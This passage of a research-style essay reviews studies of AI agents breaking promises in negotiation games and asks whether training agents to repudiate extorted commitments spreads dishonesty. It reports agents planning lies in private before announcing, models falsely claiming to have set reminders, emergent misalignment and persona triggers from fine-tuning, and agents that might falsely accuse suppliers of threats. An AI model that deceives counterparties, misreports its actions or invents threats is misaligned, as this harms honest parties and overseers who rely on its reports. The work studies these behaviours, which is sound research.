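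Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on this game and five others. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-30B, at 29.4%, and highest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 68.2%.

The researchers, not the models, wrote these promises. Each prompt told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had said, so that every model would face the same choices. The prompts covered every possible combination of announcements, including some that no sensible player would make. In one game, the Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and effort is costly. A model might be told that it had announced the maximum effort while everyone else had announced none, in which case keeping its word would cost it $10 and help nobody.

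The instructions also told each model to maximise its payout, and breaking an announcement carried no penalty. A model that broke its word for money was therefore following instructions, so the 56.6% is better read as evidence that an announcement alone does little to restrain a model told to make money. This still matters because a company might well give its buying agent similar instructions.

The models took some account of other players. They broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without hurting the group, but 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

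Many of them also seemed not to notice that they were breaking their word. The researchers had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most models that reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of the breach. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can be aware of something without writing it down, but it suggests that some agents may break promises because they don't consider them when deciding what to do.

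Assigning announcements to players is less artificial when the players are software than when they are people. A buying agent that promises $30,000 on Monday may start a new session on Friday and know about the promise only from a record. But that record would normally include why the agent made the promise and what the supplier did in return, which the prompts in these games left out.

### Announcements of their own

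Shi and colleagues expected that models which broke assigned announcements would probably break their own as well. A companion paper, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested this with groups of five agents that played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, chose what to announce publicly and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

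When all five agents in a group ran on the same model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% to 98.6%. No model covered that whole range, but each model's share varied greatly from game to game.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
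| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Claude kept its word every time in the Weakest Link, but a player in that game gains nothing by promising high effort and then making a low one, because its own low effort reduces its reward. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to accept a loss or everyone loses heavily, so each player does better if another volunteers. Claude broke most of its announcements in that game.

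In the games where models broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches were planned in advance, with the agent writing privately that it would announce one thing and do another. These agents were lying when they made the promise, which is the wrong Hume described, rather than changing their minds later. But the prompts may have encouraged this by asking each agent separately what it would do and what it would say.

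Some broken announcements hurt no one. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and its groups earned almost the full $3 each. GPT-5.2 said it would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, and its groups earned $2 each.

Experience sometimes made agents more honest. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% of its announcements throughout that game when it played with copies of itself. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both usually announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. They trusted each other more but earned no more, because they still weren't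 cooperating.

Llama fared badly in mixed groups. When the other agents announced that they would order cheaply, it tended to do so, and they then ordered the expensive dish at its expense. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. In the parts case, a supplier's agent that believed announcements, as Llama did, might ship in return for a promise of $30,000, while one that gave them no weight would ask for cash.

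Stakes mattered as well as incentives. In Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2 acted roughly as it had declared about 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 72% and Gemini 3 Flash 50%. Claude matched its declarations 84% of the time when it took mild actions, but most of its severe actions went further than it had declared. Opponents who judged Claude by how it kept its word on small matters would have trusted it too much when the stakes were high.

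In all these declarations, the other players choose at the same time as the agent, so nobody has already given something up in reliance on its word. The manufacturer's supplier, by contrast, has already shipped the parts by the time the $30,000 falls due. An agent might take a promise more seriously after receiving what it bargained for, or it might see that it has nothing left to gain by paying.

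### Promises that an agent can't carry out

An agent can also break its word without choosing to. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that an agent had no tools or software to keep. For example, a chatbot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow" but be unable to do so because it runs only when the user writes to it.

The researchers gave models 293 requests of this kind, such as to set a reminder or have a colleague call back, and varied which tools the models had. With no tools and no information about what they could do later, four small models that anyone can download failed in 45.9% of responses, sometimes by claiming to have already set a reminder that didn't exist. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model and the newest in any of these studies of promises, failed in 4.4%, mostly avoiding empty promises by declining or asking questions. It also graded all the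 responses, including its own, though the researchers checked a sample of its grades for the small models' responses against human judgments.

Using better models didn't eliminate the problem, since every model sometimes promised to do something it had a tool for and then didn't use the tool. When the small models had no way to carry out the request, telling them plainly what they could and couldn't do once the conversation ended cut their failures nearly in half. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool but didn't use it.

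A buying agent under threat could easily promise something it has no means of doing. If it writes "our accounts department will pay you on Friday" but can't notify that department, the payment won't arrive, even though nobody decided to withhold it. The supplier would probably take this for a deliberate breach. Ash made a similar promise when it agreed to leave a server that it had no means of leaving.

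### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies measures whether an agent keeps a promise made under threat. In the scheduling test, an agent yielded by booking the hour, which ended the run, so it never had a promise to keep or break. In the studies of promises, agents could break their word, but they had not given it to escape a threat.

The missing number, the share of coerced promises that agents keep, affects whether threatening them is profitable. Suppose a buying agent yields to 73% of threats, the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini gave up the hour. The supplier demands $30,000, loses $10,000 whenever it carries out a threat, and pays nothing to make one. It then profits if the manufacturer keeps more than about 12% of its coerced promises. GPT-5.2 kept 3.3% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and 84.7% in the Weakest Link. The supplier would lose about $2,000 per threat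 at the lower rate and earn about $15,800 at the higher one. These figures combine different models and games, so they don't predict anything about a real buying agent, but they show that the existing evidence can't settle whether threatening one would be profitable.

It is hard to guess whether a threat would make models more or less likely to keep a promise. Models learn from text in which many people say that coerced promises don't count, which might make them more willing to break such promises. But developers also train models to be honest and dependable, and a model might apply that training to any promise in its records. The principal's instructions could easily outweigh both influences.

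An experiment could test whether agents keep promises made under threat. A supplier's agent would threaten a buying agent and accept a promise of later payment, and the threat would be removed before the payment was due. The buying agent would need a working way to pay, so that being unable to pay wouldn't be mistaken for refusing. A second group of agents would make the same promise freely, perhaps in return for faster delivery. Without that group, an agent that had merely forgotten its promise, as some did in Wei and colleagues' experiment, could be mistaken for one that had refused to honor it.

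## Does training an agent to resist extortion make it less reliable?

A developer can train an agent to give in to threats less often or to keep fewer of the promises it makes under threat, and these changes have different side effects. An agent that learns to refuse a supplier's threat doesn't break any promises in training, while one that learns to promise the supplier $30,000 and then withhold it breaks a promise in every training example.

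### Three training targets

The table compares three behaviours a developer might aim for, using the parts case. It assumes the supplier always carries out its threat after a refusal.

| Training target | Is the agent honest? | Manufacturer's loss per threat | Supplier's profit per threat | Can an honest supplier trust its promises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to promise under threat | Yes | $200,000 | −$10,000 | Yes |
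| Promise, then repudiate | No | $0, until suppliers demand cash | $0, until suppliers demand cash | Only if it is sure the agent won't call the deal coerced |
| Promise only what it will perform | Yes | $30,000 if it promises | $30,000 if it promises | Yes |

To teach an agent to resist extortion, a developer would show it threats followed by refusals. This training would not harm an honest supplier that sells the agent faster delivery on credit, though the supplier may suffer if the agent mistakes its warnings for threats.

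Training the second behaviour requires examples in which the agent, under threat, writes "we will pay you on Friday" and then doesn't pay. These examples teach the agent to lie about what it intends to do and to disregard its own record of what it promised. An honest supplier that hears about this can't easily tell which promises the agent will treat as coerced. If the supplier bargained hard over the price, it may reasonably ask for cash instead of a promise to pay.

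In a milder version, the agent makes the promise and reports the threat, and a manager decides whether to keep the promise. To stay honest, the agent would have to warn the supplier that the agent's company may cancel, and the supplier might then refuse to ship.

The third behaviour protects the manufacturer only if the agent rarely gives in to threats. An agent that never promises anything under threat meets the first and third targets together, since it has no coerced promises to break. An agent that gives in rarely and at random can also keep the promises it makes. Resisting extortion therefore conflicts with keeping promises only if the agent resists by promising and then breaking the promise.

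### Could training on broken promises spread?

The main worry about the second target is that the agent will learn a broader lesson than intended. The developer wants to teach the agent that coerced promises don't bind, but the examples also fit the lesson that promises don't bind when breaking them saves money.

Training a model on one narrow task does sometimes make it behave badly on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 20% for such answers, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

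One of the original control experiments gives more reason to hope that an agent trained to resist extortion would still keep its ordinary promises. The researchers trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the legitimate request explains the code, so the training doesn't teach the model that the assistant means harm. Refusing to keep an extorted promise also has an innocent explanation, which a developer could include in every training example.

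However, the explanation may not be enough. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned if the test questions were worded like the training requests, compared with almost none if they were worded ordinarily. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

Another of their experiments is closer to how a company would train a buying agent, because only a small share of the training data showed bad behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

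The same thing could happen to an agent trained on many ordinary deals and a few examples of repudiating coerced promises. It might pass a general test of honesty but become dishonest in conversations that resemble threats. For example, it might lie to a supplier that honestly reports a flooded warehouse and asks for $30,000 to ship from elsewhere. Its dishonesty might also extend beyond promises, since the misaligned answers in these experiments ranged well beyond the behaviour in the training data.

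Further training on good behaviour helps a great deal. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers under coding cues fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the cues.

### Does the damage reach honesty?

Writing insecure code is very different from breaking a promise. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer, whether narrow training makes a model lie under pressure. The test used MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief with a plain question and then gives the model a reason to say something else. In one example, a model knows that a product contains harmful substances, and a customer asks whether the product is safe.

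Training on wrong answers made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, less honest on most of these tests. On factual questions, it scored 34.3 after training on wrong maths and 56.9 after training on correct maths. Medical advice had a similar effect, with scores of 38.0 after wrong advice and 55.1 after correct advice. On a test about spreading disinformation, training on wrong maths didn't lower the score, but training on insecure code cut it from 71.2 to 36.8.

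Small amounts of bad data sometimes made models less honest. When wrong medical answers made up 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% compared with the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that all four models it tested became more dishonest and deceptive after training that included misaligned samples.

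Honesty can also change separately from other behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from Llama 3.3 70B from zero to 40.7%, but lowered its MASK honesty score only from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then raised the honesty score to 79.4%, yet the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from a general alignment score whether an agent has stayed honest, and probably can't tell whether it still keeps its promises.

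None of these experiments measured promise-keeping. MASK tests whether a model will contradict its current beliefs, so it wouldn't detect an agent that sincerely promised to pay and later dropped the promise. The training data also differed from what a buying agent would be trained on. Wrong medical advice harms the person who asked for help, while repudiating an extorted promise harms only the extortionist.

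That difference might protect the agent, but training on harmless data can also cause misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports emergent misalignment in a model trained to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. This evidence makes it reasonable to fear that training an agent to repudiate extorted commitments will make it less likely to keep its other promises, but we can't use it to estimate how much less likely.

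### Inoculation prompting

Developers use inoculation prompting to contain this kind of spread. They train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated it with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. They argue that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

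They then trained models on insecure code, on cheating at measured tasks, and on the odd tastes, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Emergent misalignment fell substantially in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it even without the instruction. The wording mattered, since a similar instruction that didn't mention errors in the code had no such effect.

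A developer who wanted to train an agent to repudiate coerced promises could add "You break your word whenever it benefits you" to the training examples. If the technique works as it did for code, the agent would still learn to repudiate coerced promises, but not to break its word whenever doing so benefits it. A narrower instruction such as "You break promises made under threat" might suppress the behaviour the developer wants, as the Spanish instruction suppressed Spanish, though nobody has tried either instruction.

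The instruction can also become a trigger for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction telling it to do so. When they included the same instruction in later tests, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a different experiment, they used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to stop a model from adopting a Hitler persona. Some of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

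That result should worry anyone who plans to inoculate a negotiating agent. A company would naturally tell its agent "Never break your word". This instruction means the opposite of the inoculation but shares several words with it, so it could sometimes bring back the promise-breaking it forbids.

Training the model on its reasoning as well as its answers reduces this problem. Under the original instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after ordinary training and 3.1% of the time when the training data included the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Anthropic researchers, who found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the reinforcement learning used for real models. Inoculation is worth using, but developers should test the agent with instructions that resemble the inoculation before trusting it.

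### People manage to make the exception

Courts have long let victims cancel coerced agreements, and businesses still rely on contracts. The New York judges who let Loral recover its money from Austin didn't make other suppliers doubt that New York enforces ordinary price agreements. Adam Smith's gentleman could presumably still borrow money from a friend after refusing to pay the highwayman the five pounds he had promised. Armies forbid some prisoners to give their parole, but they require any prisoner who is allowed to give it to keep his word.

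So the exception for coerced promises needn't destroy the rule. But several things help people keep the exception narrow, and a model in training may lack them. People have usually kept many ordinary promises before they meet an extortionist, and they risk lawsuits and lost friendships if they stretch the exception. In a contested case, a court decides whether the exception applies, rather than the person who wants to escape the promise.

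A developer can provide some of these supports. The training data could contain hundreds of kept promises for each repudiated one, including many where breaking the promise would have saved the agent money. The fish recipes suggest that mixing alone won't remove the problem, so some of the kept promises should come from tense negotiations in which no one makes a threat.

The developer could also put the exception in the model's instructions without changing its training. Wei and colleagues' experiment with a one-paragraph policy suggests that a capable model can follow an explicit exception without being trained to break promises, though weaker models followed the policy less reliably.

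Shi and colleagues found that current models already break many of the announcements they make in games, especially when they gain by it. A developer who trains such a model to break coerced promises is therefore starting with an agent that isn't fully reliable. The training could make the model less reliable still, or it could make it more reliable if it included enough examples of keeping promises to its own disadvantage.

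### Crying duress

An agent that is allowed to back out of coerced deals gains by calling other deals coerced. Suppose it promised $30,000 in the non-renewal variant, where the supplier merely declined to continue at the old price. If the agent reports that "the supplier threatened to cut us off" and the manufacturer then refuses to pay, the manufacturer saves $30,000. Training that rewards the agent for saving money would reward this misleading report as much as a true report of extortion, so the agent would learn to describe ordinary bargaining as threats.

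Honest mistakes alone can make repudiation a bad policy. Suppose a manufacturer's agents make 1,000 promises of $30,000 each in a year, and suppliers extort ten of them. The agents recognise nine of the ten but also wrongly flag 2% of the other 990, so about 20 of the 29 suppliers they accuse are innocent. Repudiating the nine coerced promises saves $270,000. If each wrongful repudiation costs $20,000 in legal fees and lost goodwill, even though the manufacturer eventually pays its bill, the mistakes cost about $400,000. The manufacturer would have done better to pay everyone, including the extortionists.

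In general, repudiation pays for itself only if

shD > (1 − s)fL

where s is the share of promises that suppliers extorted, h is the share of those that the agent recognises, D is the sum saved on each, f is the false-alarm rate, and L is the cost of each false alarm. With the figures above, f has to stay below about 1.4%. The table shows the manufacturer's yearly gain or loss for other values, keeping the 90% recognition rate.

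| Extorted promises per 1,000 | 0.5% false alarms | 2% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$73,000 | −$373,000 | −$972,000 |
| 10 | +$171,000 | −$126,000 | −$720,000 |
| 100 | +$2.61 million | +$2.34 million | +$1.8 million |

These figures leave out deterrence, which could save the manufacturer much more. But as deterrence makes real threats rarer, a larger share of the agent's accusations will be false. After the policy has worked for years, nearly every supplier the agent accuses may be honest.

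An agent that refuses to make commitments under threat has less reason to claim duress later. If it mistakes a supplier's real cost increase for extortion and refuses to pay more, the parts don't arrive, and the agent's developer will notice quickly. If an agent instead agrees and then repudiates the deal after the parts arrive, it saves money at once, and the damage appears months later as suppliers tighten their terms.

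Several precautions would limit false claims. The developer could require the agent to report a threat before it promises anything, when it doesn't yet know whether the deal will turn out badly. A separate model could judge whether the message was a threat without seeing how much money is at stake. The developer could also penalise false alarms during training in proportion to their cost. In the example, each false alarm costs two-thirds as much as a correct claim saves, but honest deals outnumber coerced ones by 99 to one. Training on equal numbers of honest and coerced deals would therefore hide most of the losses from false alarms.

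### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers publish rules relevant to these targets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have. Honesty isn't one of the document's absolute limits, but it comes close. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with".

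"Anyone" includes the supplier. The document says that when Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. Claude may treat an adversarial agent "with suspicion", but this doesn't permit lying to it. Promising $30,000 with no intention of paying would therefore break the rules, even under threat.

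Some evasions would also be deceptive, because the constitution counts misleading hints and statements as deception even when they are technically true. An agent that answered a supplier's threat with "our accounts team processes invoices on Fridays", hoping the supplier would take this as a promise, would be deceiving the supplier. But the agent may decline to share information, so it could refuse to discuss whether its company pays extortionists.

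Askell and colleagues justify this strictness with an argument similar to the one for having a policy. Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. They generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but make an exception where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Extortion is a clear example of such manipulation, so a firm rule against making promises under threat would fit their approach.

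They also share the worry about narrow training. In their experience, teaching Claude even quite narrow behaviour often affects its broader understanding of what it is. For example, if Claude were taught to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. An agent trained to repudiate commitments made under threat might similarly conclude that it keeps its word only when convenient.

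OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and care includes following professional norms and "doing work people can rely on". An agent that made insincere promises would do badly on both honesty and care. Care also extends to the circumstances of everyone the agent's work affects, which would include an honest supplier waiting to be paid.

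Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new Spec lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk. He also quotes a passage under which a model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. That supports letting a manager decide whether to cancel a coerced promise, even when the agent is sure what the manager will say.

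Models don't always follow written rules. OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those rates cover the whole document, so compliance on promises could be higher or lower.

### How to test it

Researchers could extend the comparison of coerced and free promises to measure whether training an agent to resist extortion makes it less likely to keep ordinary promises. In every run, the supplier would deliver the parts and then send a bill for an extra $30,000. The researchers would vary whether the supplier had made a threat and whether the agent had made a promise.

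| | The agent promised $30,000 | The agent promised nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | It promised in order to stop the supplier from withholding the parts | The supplier threatened to withhold the parts, but its head office shipped them before the agent replied |
| **No threat** | It promised in return for faster delivery | The supplier delivered early without being asked, and billed for it |

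The runs without a promise show how readily the agent pays bills in general. Suppose that, when there is no threat, an agent pays 90% of the bills it promised to pay and 10% of the others, so a promise raises the rate by 80 percentage points. If training lowers the two rates to 80% and 0%, the agent has become less willing to pay bills in general, but a promise still raises the rate by 80 points. If the rates change to 60% and 10%, training has reduced the effect of a promise to 50 points.

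The researchers would run this test on the original model, on a copy trained for each of the three targets, and on two control copies. One control would learn from ordinary negotiations without threats, serving the same purpose as the secure-code models in the original experiment. The other would learn to repudiate extorted commitments from examples that always explain why, serving the same purpose as the models whose users asked for insecure code.

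An agent trained to refuse will rarely promise anything under threat, and the few promises it makes may be unusual. To get enough cases, the researchers could also give each agent a record of a promise from an earlier session, together with the messages that led to it. These runs are less natural than those in which the agent makes the promise itself, so the researchers should report the two separately.

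They should measure:

- how often each agent yields to a threat, and how often it pays afterwards;
- how often it keeps promises it made freely, which is the main test of reliability;
- how often it plans to break a promise as it makes it, using a private planning step like the one in Shi and colleagues' repeated games;
- how often it reports a threat when the supplier only bargained hard or gave an honest warning;
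- whether it makes more such reports after the market price has fallen, when it would profit from escaping the deal.

Some of the freely made promises should appear in conversations that resemble the training examples, with a tight deadline, a supplier that mentions a possible stoppage, or an instruction never to break a promise. Without such conversations, the experiment could miss the kind of damage that the fish recipes caused. The researchers should also include the pointless threats that Oesterheld and colleagues used, to see whether an agent reacts to danger or just to threatening words.

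Detecting a fall in kept promises from 95% to 90% would take about 430 runs for each version of the agent. Checking the false-alarm rate takes fewer runs. If an agent reports no threats in 220 honest negotiations, the researchers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1.4%, the point at which repudiation stopped being worthwhile in the example.
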